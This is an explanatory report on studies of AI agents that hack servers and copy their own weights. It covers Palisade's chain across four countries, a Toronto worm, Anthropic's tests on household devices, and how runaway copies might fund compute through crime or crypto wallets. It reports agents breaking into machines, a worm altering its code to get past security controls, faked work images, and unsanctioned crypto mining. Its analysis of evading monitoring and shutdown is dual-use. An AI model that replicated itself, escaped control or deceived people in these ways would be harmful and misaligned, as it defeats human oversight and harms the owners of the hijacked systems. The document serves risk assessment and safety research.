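The best-known result is the chain across rented machines in four countries. The researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once, on the first machine, with an instruction that contained no attack code and nothing about the later targets. The agent broke into the second machine, installed its weights and harness there, passed on the instruction and started the copy, which did the same to the third machine. The chain reached the fourth machine after 2 hours and 41 minutes, an average of roughly 54 minutes per copy. The researchers stopped it there, with the last copy working and able to continue. The run proves that an unaided chain is possible over the real internet, but a single success doesn't show how often such chains would succeed.

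Palisade also built a public simulator that extends its measurements to a world with unlimited targets. In one scenario, Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours. At an 81% success rate per round, one copy becomes 13,000 in about 16 rounds of 45 minutes. The calculation apparently uses Opus's success rate for every copy, even though the copies that Opus made in the experiment ran Qwen. The researchers call the figure an upper limit, according to The Decoder.

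### How far the results carry over to real networks

Air and colleagues made the early steps much easier than they would be for an agent on the open internet. They told their agent which machine to attack. Each target had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, such as web application firewalls, limits on repeated requests or intrusion detection. Each also stored a login for the underlying machine where an attacker could reach it through the web application, which real applications rarely do. Every target had GPUs and disk space suitable for the model.

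Any one of these differences could stop an attempt. The researchers think the hardest part in practice would be finding servers that have suitable GPUs, are reachable from the internet and are weak enough for current open-weight models to break into, though they didn't test this. Only a small share of internet-facing servers have the right hardware, but the hardware requirements are falling. The largest Qwen model needed two GPUs, which cost a total of $5 to $8 an hour to rent, while the two newer, smaller models each ran on a single older GPU at $1 to $2 an hour. Air and colleagues expect those smaller models to also fit on the best consumer graphics cards.

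Outside security experts mostly accepted the result but doubted that it would carry over to real networks. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and thought that even a medium level of monitoring at a company could make the outcome look far less scary. Landymore quotes these remarks from the Guardian in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. O'Reilly thought the test was probably the first time a model had exploited flaws to copy itself to a new server, though he added that malware has been copying itself for decades.

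In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence describes the experiment as a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. He worries more about criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks than about a model roaming the internet on its own. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School calls the system "a worm with a planner attached", but says the improvement within twelve months is new.

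O'Reilly's most specific objection is the size of the files. Sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network after every break-in would be very conspicuous, and he thinks it would almost certainly get the agent caught before the spread got out of control. The largest Qwen model is 119 gigabytes, which takes at least 16 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second and more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed. Good monitoring on an ordinary office network has a fair chance of detecting this.

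The objection is weaker for the machines that would be most useful to an agent. Many machines with good GPUs belong to organisations that routinely move large models or download them from Hugging Face, as some of the agents did. Copying a smaller model is also less noticeable. If Qwen3.6-27B takes up about one byte per parameter, as its larger relative does, its weights come to less than 30 gigabytes. Watkins makes a stronger point when he says that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos can't currently replicate because of the resources it needs, but this doesn't apply to the smaller models that copied themselves.

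Palisade's researchers concede that hardened defences would stop most attempts immediately, and in the paper they describe their main contribution as the copying that follows a successful break-in. They disagree with the critics mainly about how long the barriers will last. They expect open-weight models to become much better at hacking soon, but they also note that AI agents can help defenders repair flaws, and they leave open which side will gain more. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director and a co-author, goes further and warns that the world is rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. The experiment only partly supports that warning, because it didn't test stealing a closed model's weights, finding targets or surviving attempts at removal.

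### What the companies' safety frameworks now require

While these results were improving, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving replication a smaller role in the policies that govern their own models.

Anthropic's policy originally listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards. Version 2.0, from October 2024, made it a "checkpoint" that didn't by itself require those safeguards, and version 3.0 dropped it from the thresholds, according to Air and colleagues. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a comprehensive rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026, the same month the company released Opus 4.6.

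Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) has four thresholds, none of them specific to replication. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI that could automate research in important fields, and one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. The last comes closest to covering replication, but it applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage leading to a much higher risk of global catastrophe. An agent trying to escape from inside an AI company could fall under it, but it isn't aimed at a fairly simple agent spreading across other people's servers.

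Pan and colleagues note that OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework counted self-replication with minimal human instruction among its critical risks. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, concentrates on three "Tracked Categories", which don't include autonomous replication and adaptation. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* places it among the "Research Categories", areas that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. OpenAI said it was still developing threat models and tests for these areas. Air and colleagues interpret the change to mean that replication no longer affects whether OpenAI can release a model.

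The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected at the time, in his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, that defending only against moves one can describe in detail is doomed, especially for autonomous replication. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, includes loss of control, a broader category than replication, among its four groups of risk tiers.

Hacking scores alone can miss a change in an agent's ability to replicate. In the Palisade experiment, Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 were equally good at breaking in, but only one of them could usually leave a working model behind. There is still a reasonable case for tracking hacking instead of replication, because breaking into a defended machine is probably the hardest of the five steps, and the ability is dangerous whether or not the agent copies itself afterwards. OpenAI does track hacking, and announced on 7 August in *Responding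 to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model.

Neither company's policy covers Alibaba's Qwen models, which were the ones that copied their own weights.

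## Running on stolen computers

The Qwen copies in Palisade's experiments all ran on powerful GPUs, which most computers on the internet lack. An agent living on hijacked computers could look for the few machines that have such GPUs, or try to run on the many that don't. Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, built a worm that looks for GPU machines and lets weaker ones share them. In a study for Anthropic, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested household devices, including cheap television boxes.

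### What a copy needs from a machine

To run its own model, a copy needs enough memory to hold the weights, a fast enough processor, disk space for the file and a network connection. Memory usually rules out the most machines. A simple formula gives the minimum:

memory for the weights in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits per parameter. Anyone can round them to 8 or 4 bits, which saves memory but makes the model somewhat less accurate. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, has 8 billion parameters, so its weights need 8 billion × 16 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 16 gigabytes. At 4 bits they need 4 gigabytes. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B has 122 billion parameters and needs 61 gigabytes even at 4 bits.

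| Model | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 2 GB | 1 GB | 0.5 GB |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 244 GB | 122 GB | 61 GB |

Real file sizes differ somewhat from these figures. Air and colleagues had to move 119 gigabytes for the largest Qwen model, which is close to the 8-bit figure. The smallest model in the table is 768 megabytes at 4 bits, about 50% more than the formula gives, probably because some parts of it are stored at more than 4 bits.

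A model also needs memory for the text it is processing. In the Toronto experiments, a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory could handle about three requests at once after loading the model, and one with 96 gigabytes could handle about six. An agent that serves many copies from one machine therefore needs much more memory than the weights take up.

Speed is measured in tokens (words or parts of words) per second. It depends largely on how fast the machine can read the weights from memory, which it has to do for each new token. Some models use only a fraction of their weights at a time. The "A10B" in the Qwen model's name means it uses about 10 billion of its 122 billion weights for each token, so it runs much faster than its size suggests but still needs enough memory to hold all 122 billion.

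Internet speed matters most while the agent is copying itself to another computer. Sending a 4-gigabyte file over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second takes about 27 minutes. After that, an agent that runs on one machine needs little bandwidth because it mostly exchanges text.

Very small models fit almost anywhere, but they may be of little use to an agent. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, put the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on a cheap home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory and gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules but tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. This was one evening's test of one model, but breaking into a computer takes many more steps than switching on a light.

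### The Toronto worm

In June 2026, Guan and colleagues published experiments with a worm that uses an unmodified open-weight model from 2025. The model fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. They released the worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. Each run started from one attacking machine and continued for seven days without human help. They gave the worm no advance information about the network or its flaws.

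The worm could change its own code, and occasionally did so to get around security controls. The researchers therefore didn't trust its logs alone and independently inspected the machines to confirm that a copy was running.

On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws, took full control of 23.1 machines (70% of the network) and started a copy of itself on 20.4 (62%). The longest chain of copies in a run averaged about five generations, and two of the 15 runs reached seven.

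Only 44% of the worm's attempts to break in succeeded, a much lower rate than these totals suggest. When an attempt failed, the worm had usually chosen a suitable method but made a mistake in the code. Another copy could then try the same machine later with a different plan. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, four attempts on each machine would be enough to break into about 90% of them. But around ten machines per run were never broken into during the week, so some targets must have been much harder than others.

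Once the worm controlled a machine, it installed itself 88% of the time. Palisade's agents mostly failed at this stage, and the harness probably explains much of the difference. Guan and colleagues found that their model also made frequent errors when it had to install everything itself, so they gave it ready-made tools for the routine parts and left it to handle whatever went wrong. Someone only has to write these tools once, because every later copy of the worm includes them.

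The worm also exploited flaws that became public after its model's training data ended. Three of the machines had such flaws, made public in April and May 2026. The worm looked up published information about them and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). A traditional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so fixing those flaws stops its spread. The 2017 WannaCry worm, for example, used a flaw that had had a fix available for months. An AI worm can switch to another flaw, including one that owners have had only a few days to fix.

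### How weak machines share a model

Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with GPUs. The worm is designed to install both the model and the harness on any of these it captures. The other 28 run only the harness and rely on the GPU machines for the model. If one GPU machine becomes overloaded or goes offline, the machines that rely on it send their requests to another. The surviving copies can also break back into a machine that has been cleaned.

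With several GPU machines running, defenders could not stop the worm by switching off any single machine. They would have to shut down every GPU machine the worm could reach, which would leave the other copies with no model to generate their instructions. Guan and colleagues' claim that the worm would keep working if any subset of the infected machines were disabled is therefore too strong. The worm would still depend on a small number of GPU machines, which defenders could look for by checking which GPUs were unexpectedly busy.

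The 15 main runs didn't test this protection either. The researchers had only 30 GPUs for 15 networks running at once, so they pooled the GPUs outside the networks. Each copy passed its requests back through the copies before it to the first attacking machine, which forwarded them to the pool. Switching off that first machine would have cut every copy in the network off from its model.

In a separate test, the researchers connected real GPUs and gave the worm administrator access, so it only had to install itself. In 22 of 32 attempts (69%), it set up a working model server and started a copy of itself that used that server. When it could also fall back on the shared pool, it started a copy in 30 of 32 attempts. These results make the decentralised design plausible, since a worm that can retry would probably get the model running on most GPU machines it controls. But nobody has yet shown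 a network of copies surviving on captured GPUs while defenders switch some of them off.

The shared pool also affects the measured speed. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, partly because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. Guan and colleagues warn that an attacker starting with a single GPU might be slower. But the pool didn't grow as the worm captured machines, which may help explain why the number of copies rose fairly steadily and then levelled off. On a network with many GPUs, each one it captured would add capacity.

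### An easy network and a conspicuous worm

The researchers had planted at least one flaw in every machine in the test network. None of the machines had antivirus software, an active firewall or a system for detecting intruders. All of them could reach one another, whereas many companies divide their networks so that an intruder in one part can't easily get into the rest. The flaws were realistic, and criminals have used many of them in real attacks. But in a real company the worm would have to find the vulnerable machines among many well-protected ones, and each failed attempt could set off an alarm.

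Guan and colleagues deliberately left out encrypted communication and ways to disguise the worm's code or remove its traces, because these would have made it more useful to criminals. The worm therefore left regular patterns in network traffic and logins that monitoring software could look for. An attacker could add concealment, and the researchers think the model could help to plan it. Their experiment didn't measure how well that would work, so the 62% infection rate applies only when nobody is trying to stop the worm.

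GPUs that could run the model are plentiful. Guan and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue and reported prices that the company shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most with at least 80 gigabytes of memory. But a worm can use only those it can reach and break into, and owners have good reason to watch hardware that costs $25,000 or more apiece.

### Anthropic's tests on household devices

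Household devices are far weaker than data-centre GPUs, but there are many more of them, and their owners rarely check what the devices are doing. In a study published on 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman argue that people would struggle to stop an agent spread over smart ovens and unbranded television boxes, because turning off any one machine would not be enough. Unlike ordinary malware, such an agent could also work out how to use a device it had never encountered.

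Their main experiments tested different parts of this idea.

| Devices | What did the setting up | Model that ran on the devices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 television boxes | The researchers | Gemma 4 26B | 0.39 tokens per second |
| Nine types of hardware | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | It ran on eight of the nine |
| Eight simulated Android devices | GLM-5.2, on a separate server | Llama 3.1 8B | All eight in four of five trials |

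The television boxes cost about $55 each and had 4 gigabytes of memory, according to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese press account. Gemma 4 26B needs about 13 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, so no box could hold it alone. The researchers gave each box two of the model's layers, the successive stages through which it processes text. To produce each token, the boxes have to work in sequence, each passing its result to the next.

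At 0.39 tokens per second, each token takes about 2.6 seconds, or 0.17 seconds per box. The boxes were on one local network, but a real agent's boxes might be in 15 different homes. If each transfer between homes added 0.05 seconds, a token would take about 3.3 seconds. So distance alone wouldn't make the setup unworkable, provided the devices could connect to one another through their owners' routers.

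Unreliable devices would be a bigger problem. A group of 15 boxes stops working when one goes offline, until another takes over its layers. 量子位 writes that unplugging any one box would make no difference to the network, which may be true of a botnet with millions of devices, but not of a group this small. If each box were on 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 would be on together only 46% of the time. The agent could keep spare copies of each layer, but would then need more than 15 boxes for every working model.

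In the hardware test, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters, tried to install another small model on unfamiliar machines. It got Llama 3.1 8B running on eight of nine types of hardware, including a small Nvidia board, a Mac and a computer with a gaming GPU.

The small model also did better when it could read notes from earlier failures. When an agent got stuck, the harness started a new one and gave it the previous agent's notes on errors and attempted fixes. 量子位 reports that the success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones, without any change to the model's weights. Letting the small model ask Claude Opus 4.8 for advice didn't help, because it couldn't come up with useful questions. Notes like these are only text, so a spreading agent could easily pass them on to its copies. Success rates from isolated attempts may therefore underestimate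 what a population of copies could do.

The test with GLM-5.2 came closest to full replication. The researchers set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and planted the first copy on one of them. GLM-5.2 then had to find the others, gain access, transfer the files, start the model and continue from there. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model in the test to complete the whole process.

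Two features of this test made it much easier than real replication. Each device had an open port that accepted connections without a login, so GLM-5.2 didn't have to break in. Zhou and Freeman therefore call the result an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2 also ran on a separate server throughout, because the simulated devices were too small for it. The devices received Llama 3.1 8B, which did not direct the spread, so switching off the server would have stopped it. Saxton quotes the researchers as acknowledging that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

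Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers had designed the setup to succeed. The Dispute Index reports that he saw no hacking, agency or self-replication in the experiments. He is largely right about hacking, and he is right about self-replication, since GLM-5.2 installed a different model and never copied itself. His claim about agency is less convincing, because GLM-5.2 carried out a long series of steps on its own, which the other open-weight models in the same test couldn't do.

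The open ports are also less artificial than they may seem. Kimwolf, a botnet made up largely of unbranded Android boxes and cheap routers, had more than two million devices at its peak, according to 量子位. Its operators captured them with ordinary malware and didn't need a language model. We can't tell from Kimwolf, however, how many household devices have this particular weakness.

Moving the files might be easier to hide in a home than on a monitored office network. 量子位 mentions that network operators can look for television boxes that suddenly transfer several gigabytes, but a box also downloads that much when somebody watches a film. Large uploads would be a better sign, since the owner has little reason to send that much data.

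### What an agent could do at this speed

At 0.39 tokens per second, the group of 15 television boxes produces about 34,000 tokens a day, or roughly 25,000 words if a token averages three-quarters of a word. The times below assume that the boxes run without interruption, and include only the time the model spends writing. Reading long web pages or error messages would add to them.

| Output | Assumed length | Time needed |
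|---|---|---|
| A short command | 50 tokens | 2 minutes |
| A 200-word email | 270 tokens | 12 minutes |
| A page and a half of planning | 1,000 tokens | 43 minutes |
| A task with 100 steps | 30,000 tokens | 21 hours |

Such an agent couldn't hold a live conversation with a fraud victim, or react quickly when somebody started to remove it. With 15 hijacked devices, it could send only about 125 individually written emails a day. It would be better suited to work without a deadline, such as writing a program and leaving it to run. The program would run at the device's normal speed, so the agent would need the slow model only to write and fix it.

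Zhou and Freeman estimate that a replicator on household devices might have a doubling time of days. The Toronto worm, which needed hundreds of model requests per target, allows a rough check. If capturing a device took 300 requests with 200 tokens of output each, the television boxes would take about 1.8 days to generate the 60,000 tokens for one attempt. With the Toronto worm's success rates for breaking in and installing itself, about 39% of attempts would succeed, so the group would capture a new device about every 4.6 days.

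But one more device isn't enough to run a second copy of Gemma 4 26B. The group has to capture another 15, which would take about ten weeks if each one needed the same effort. A doubling time of days is therefore realistic only if later devices are much easier to capture, for example because the agent can reuse a program that worked on an identical device, or if a capable enough model can fit on one or two devices. Many households own the same products, so reuse is plausible, but the estimate depends heavily on it.

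Even two million of these devices, as many as in Kimwolf, would provide little computing power. They would make about 133,000 groups of 15, which at 0.39 tokens per second per group would together produce about 52,000 tokens per second. 量子位 gives 80,000, which it equates to 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPUs. At the same rate per GPU, 52,000 would equal 26 H100s. If an H100 costs about as much to rent as the high-end GPUs that Air and colleagues used, anyone could rent 26 of them for roughly $65 to $160 an hour.

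To think faster or run more copies, an agent would do better to obtain a few good GPUs than to take over many household devices. Household devices would be harder to shut down, though, because they have hundreds of thousands of owners, each of whom can switch off only a few. Governments and companies have removed device botnets before, mostly by disrupting the servers that controlled them, but a fully decentralised agent would have no such servers.

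### Will small models catch up by the end of 2026?

Zhou and Freeman expect models with 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2's performance in their simplified test by the end of 2026, if small models keep improving at their historical rate. They call this a rough estimate, according to the Dispute Index. In October, the small models could already do many of the individual steps, but made mistakes when doing them all in a row.

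This kind of weakness can disappear quickly. Suppose replication takes 20 steps and one serious mistake ruins the attempt. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 12% of attempts. At 97% per step it succeeds in 54%, and at 99% in 82%. A modest improvement in reliability could therefore take a small model from usually failing to usually succeeding within one or two releases.

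Palisade's results also support this, since the newer Qwen3.6-27B copied itself more often than the older Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model more than four times its size. The Toronto worm suggests that a better harness could bring the date forward as well. Its model was small enough to run on a single GPU, and with ready-made tools and carefully organised notes, the worm completed the whole process many times. Zhou and Freeman's forecast is about models, but an attacker would improve both the model and the harness.

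So the forecast is plausible, though the extrapolation could easily be wrong by several months. To check it, researchers would need to rerun the eight-device test with newer small models. Higher scores on general benchmarks wouldn't be enough, because a model can get better at single tasks and still lose track of what it is doing during a long one.

Even if the forecast is correct, the test conditions were easier than those an agent running on television boxes would face. The test supplied devices with open ports, and GLM-5.2 ran on a proper server. A 30-billion-parameter model would need about 15 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter, more than three times what one box has, so it would have to be split across a group of boxes. It might then take most of a day to do a task that a server could finish in minutes, and during that time devices would drop out and connections would expire.

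Home computers with good gaming GPUs would suit such a model much better. The best consumer GPUs have 24 gigabytes of memory or more, enough to hold a 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits and leave some working memory. One of these computers could run the model many times faster than 15 television boxes, without depending on other devices. Home computers are also less closely monitored than data centres, although their owners might notice slow games or a fan running all night.

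## Earning money and renting computing power

An agent with money could rent good GPUs instead of hijacking other people's devices. If defenders took away most of its machines, it could use its savings to replace them, as long as someone would still rent to it. It could also pay people to do things it can't do itself. RentAHuman, a website mentioned in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, already lets agents hire people for jobs in the physical world.

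### What a copy costs to run

Air and colleagues give rental prices for their hardware, and these are enough to make a rough budget for a copy that runs its own model around the clock. The A100 and H100 are both Nvidia data-centre GPUs, and the A100 is older.

| Hardware | Model it can run | Per hour | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One A100 | Qwen3.6-27B | $1–2 | $24–48 | $8,800–17,500 |
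| Two H100s | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | $5–8 | $120–192 | $44,000–70,000 |

The H100 rental prices are still accurate. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026), a guide from the GPU marketplace Akash, puts most H100 rentals at $2 to $7 an hour, with a market median near $3.39. Two H100s at the median would cost about $59,000 a year. The cost depends heavily on where the agent rents. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists prices from $1.49 an hour on the marketplace Vast.ai to $6.98 on Microsoft's Azure, so two H100s could cost from $26,000 to $122,000 a year.

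SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that on-demand rentals of every GPU type sold out. In a market like that, new customers with no track record who want to pay by the hour would probably struggle to get a GPU at all, even if they could afford the list price.

Copies can save money by sharing a GPU. In the Toronto tests, a single GPU could serve about three copies at once, and three copies sharing one A100 might each pay only $8 to $16 a day. But switching off that machine would stop all three.

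### When copies can pay for more copies

An agent whose income only just covers its running costs can survive but can't grow. To grow, it has to save enough to set up another copy. Suppose each copy earns y dollars a day and spends c, and a new copy costs s to set up. A population of N copies then saves N × (y − c) a day, which pays for N × (y − c) ÷ s new copies. Dividing by N gives the growth rate:

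daily growth = (y − c) ÷ s

For example, if each copy earned $60 a day and spent $36 renting an A100 GPU at $1.50 an hour, it would have $24 a day left over. If setting up a new copy cost $240, the population could grow by 10% a day and double in about seven days. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the income or setup cost of a real population of copies.

| Income per day | Running cost per day | Setup cost | Daily growth | Doubling time |
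|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $36 | $240 | 10% | 7 days |
| $48 | $36 | $240 | 5% | 14 days |
| $60 | $36 | $1,000 | 2.4% | 29 days |
| $200 | $156 | $1,000 | 4.4% | 16 days |
| $30 | $36 | $240 | None | The copies run out of money |

Growth depends on the income left after costs, so small changes in income have large effects. In the first example, a 20% fall in income halves the growth rate, and a 40% fall stops growth.

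The formula also assumes that every copy earns as much as the first, which can't last. Growing 10% a day, one copy would become about 93,000 after four months, and together they would have to earn $5.6 million a day. Long before then, they would be competing with one another for the same customers or victims.

### Could an agent earn enough honestly?

The best evidence on lawful income comes from the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a set of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. Human reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press account. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model in November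 2026.

A better harness accounts for part of the rise. In the July tests, a second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections until it approved the work or the budget ran out. 新智元 also gives the spending limits, which allows income to be compared with cost. The projects were worth over $144,000 in total, about $600 each. The table assumes that the agents did equally well on cheap and expensive projects.

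| Model | Projects accepted | Expected income per project attempted | Spending limit per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | $97 | $150 |

An agent that always spent the full $150 limit would have lost money with GPT-5.5 or Fable 5 and broken even with Opus 4.8. At 41.3%, the expected income rises to about $248 per project, so Fable 5.2 would make an average profit of about $98 per attempt if it can do the work within the same limit. The best agents may well have gone from losing money on this kind of work to making a profit during 2026.

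Real freelancers also have to find clients and persuade them to pay, whereas the index supplies the projects. A freelancer whose work is unacceptable nearly 60% of the time would soon get terrible reviews. The agent can't easily avoid this by delivering only its good work, because AI systems are poor judges of these projects. AI reviewers tested by the index's developers overestimated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the model itself. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) similarly reports that none of six AI models met the standard the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees.

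The 41.3% score also comes from a closed model, which Anthropic can refuse to supply. If open-weight models are four to eight months behind, the best of them would now score between Opus 4.6's 4% and Fable 5's 16%. The best open-weight models are generally too large for a single A100, so a copy on a $36-a-day budget would have to use a weaker one.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* answers such doubts by pointing out that an agent could survive by making a profit in just one narrow field, or only some of the time. But any job that is profitable for a runaway agent is also profitable for a business that runs the same model openly. Businesses have bank accounts and reputations and don't need to hide, so they can charge less. Competition should push the price of such work down towards the cost of running the model, which would leave a runaway agent with little or no money for new copies.

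### Agents that already have money

The documented earnings of AI agents are modest. One agent described in *Self-Sovereign Agent* wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, just enough to rent one A100 GPU at the lowest price.

Some agents have done much better with cryptocurrency. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and its own digital wallet, became a crypto millionaire, according to the BBC. But most agents of this kind depend on issuing meme coins, novelty currencies whose value comes from public attention. A thousand copies could not all attract as much attention, so Truth Terminal's fortune is weak evidence of what an average copy would earn.

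Spending money without human help is already easier for an AI agent than earning it. An article republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC describes an agent that set up one child agent on one server. It paid over Lightning, a Bitcoin payment network that didn't require proof that the customer was human. According to the article, any OpenClaw agent with a funded wallet and the right add-on could do the same. *An AI Agent That Manages Its Own Compute and Remembers Itself*, from the blockchain company Autonomys, describes a similar proof of concept that also stores the agent's memory permanently. These examples show that the payment systems work, but not that an agent can keep its wallet funded.

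### Criminal income

Crime brings in far more money than any of these agents have earned. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists $20.9 billion in reported losses from internet crime, 26% more than in 2024. Investment fraud accounted for $8.6 billion, and $11.4 billion of the total involved cryptocurrency. The FBI classed $893 million of the losses as AI-related, but that figure includes crimes by people using AI as a tool, with no separate count for agents working on their own.

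The FBI's ransomware figure, $32 million, is far too low. It leaves out payments that victims report directly to local FBI offices, and some victims don't state an amount. Chainalysis (2026), in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, traced $820 million in payments for 2025 on public cryptocurrency ledgers and expects the total to approach or exceed $900 million as it identifies more. The latest official US total is $734 million for 2024, down from $1.1 billion in 2023, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026). Outright theft of cryptocurrency brings in more. Garcia (2025), in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto*, reports more than $3.4 billion stolen in 2025, about 59% of it by North Korea.

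Even a small share of this money would support many copies at $36 a day.

| Source of income in 2025 | Total | 1% of the total | Copies that 1% could run for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet crime reported to the FBI | $20.9 billion | $209 million | About 16,000 |
| Stolen cryptocurrency | $3.4 billion | $34 million | About 2,600 |
| Ransomware payments | $820 million | $8.2 million | About 620 |

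The table overstates what an agent could spend, because criminals have to pay accomplices and money launderers out of what their victims lose.

Criminal income is also uneven. Coveware (2026), a company that helps ransomware victims respond to attacks, reports that the average payment in the second quarter of 2026 was $1.88 million but the median was $150,000, because a few victims paid far more than the rest. Even the median payment would keep one A100 running for more than 11 years, or set up about 600 new copies at $240 each. A population funded by extortion might therefore earn nothing for months and then grow suddenly, which the formula for steady growth doesn't account for.

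Copies could survive months of low income by sharing a wallet. *Self-Sovereign Agent* compares this with giving each copy its own wallet, and with a mixed system in which each copy passes part of its surplus to the developer. If each copy kept its own money, most would run out before they had any success. A shared wallet avoids this, but whoever gains control of it can cut off every copy's funds at once. The paper predicts that shared and mixed wallets will appear first because developers can profit from them.

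More attacks don't necessarily bring in more money. Chainalysis reports that claimed ransomware attacks rose by 50% in 2025 while total payments fell by 8%, so the income per claimed attack fell by almost 40%. This figure is rough because some of the claims were false or repeated. The share of victims who paid fell from 63.8% in 2024 to less than 30%, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, and as many as 85 groups were competing for the payments. A newcomer would find this market difficult, but an agent doesn't have to support a gang's members, so it could persist on an income too small to be worth the trouble for human criminals.

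An agent could also mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations for a currency's network in return for newly issued coins. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that an agent unexpectedly attempted this while a research team affiliated with Alibaba was training it. Mining doesn't require customers or victims willing to pay. However, using a GPU for mining leaves less capacity for running the agent's model.

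### Identity checks, frozen money and accomplices

Banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and many cloud companies check who their customers are, and the models in *RepliBench* had trouble passing these checks. An agent can avoid some of them by using only cryptocurrency. Anyone who holds the secret key to a digital wallet can spend what is in it, and some suppliers of models and servers accept cryptocurrency. Wu (2026) notes in *Where AI meets blockchain* that the people who wrote the current rules for cryptocurrency didn't anticipate software making payments with no human involved.

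*Self-Sovereign Agent* emphasises that nobody can disable a digital wallet at the level of the underlying network. However, the money in the wallet may still be vulnerable. Many people hold stablecoins, which keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar, and the companies that issue them can freeze them. Tether, a large issuer, has frozen funds linked to scams and terrorism, according to Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*. Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it, but its price moves a great deal, so an agent that kept its rent money in Bitcoin could run short after a week of falling prices.

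Most cryptocurrencies also keep a public record of every payment. Koven (2022) testified to the US Senate for Chainalysis that this record allows investigations into ransomware that would be impossible with less transparent forms of payment. If an agent owns the wallet, the trail may not lead to anyone the police can arrest. But the agent has to pay for its servers, so investigators could use the trail to find the companies hosting its copies.

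Authorities can also stop money from reaching the agent. In 2025 an FBI team tried to freeze $1.16 billion in 3,900 fraud cases and froze $679 million, or 58%. In the illustrative budget, losing 58% of its income would leave a copy with about $25 a day, below its running cost of $36. But the frozen money was only about 3% of all the losses reported that year, and losing 3% would barely slow the copies down. So freezing works well when a victim reports the payment quickly and the money is still in an account that someone can block, but usually at least one of those conditions isn't met.

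Human accomplices could help an agent with identity checks and with turning stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Cryptocurrency laundering is a large industry. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) puts the amount of illicit cryptocurrency laundered in 2025 at more than $82 billion, of which Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion. But accomplices charge for their services, and an agent has little protection if they keep the money. Police can also question them. However, a person who earns well from an agent has a reason to help it recover after a shutdown.

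### Copies that rent their model

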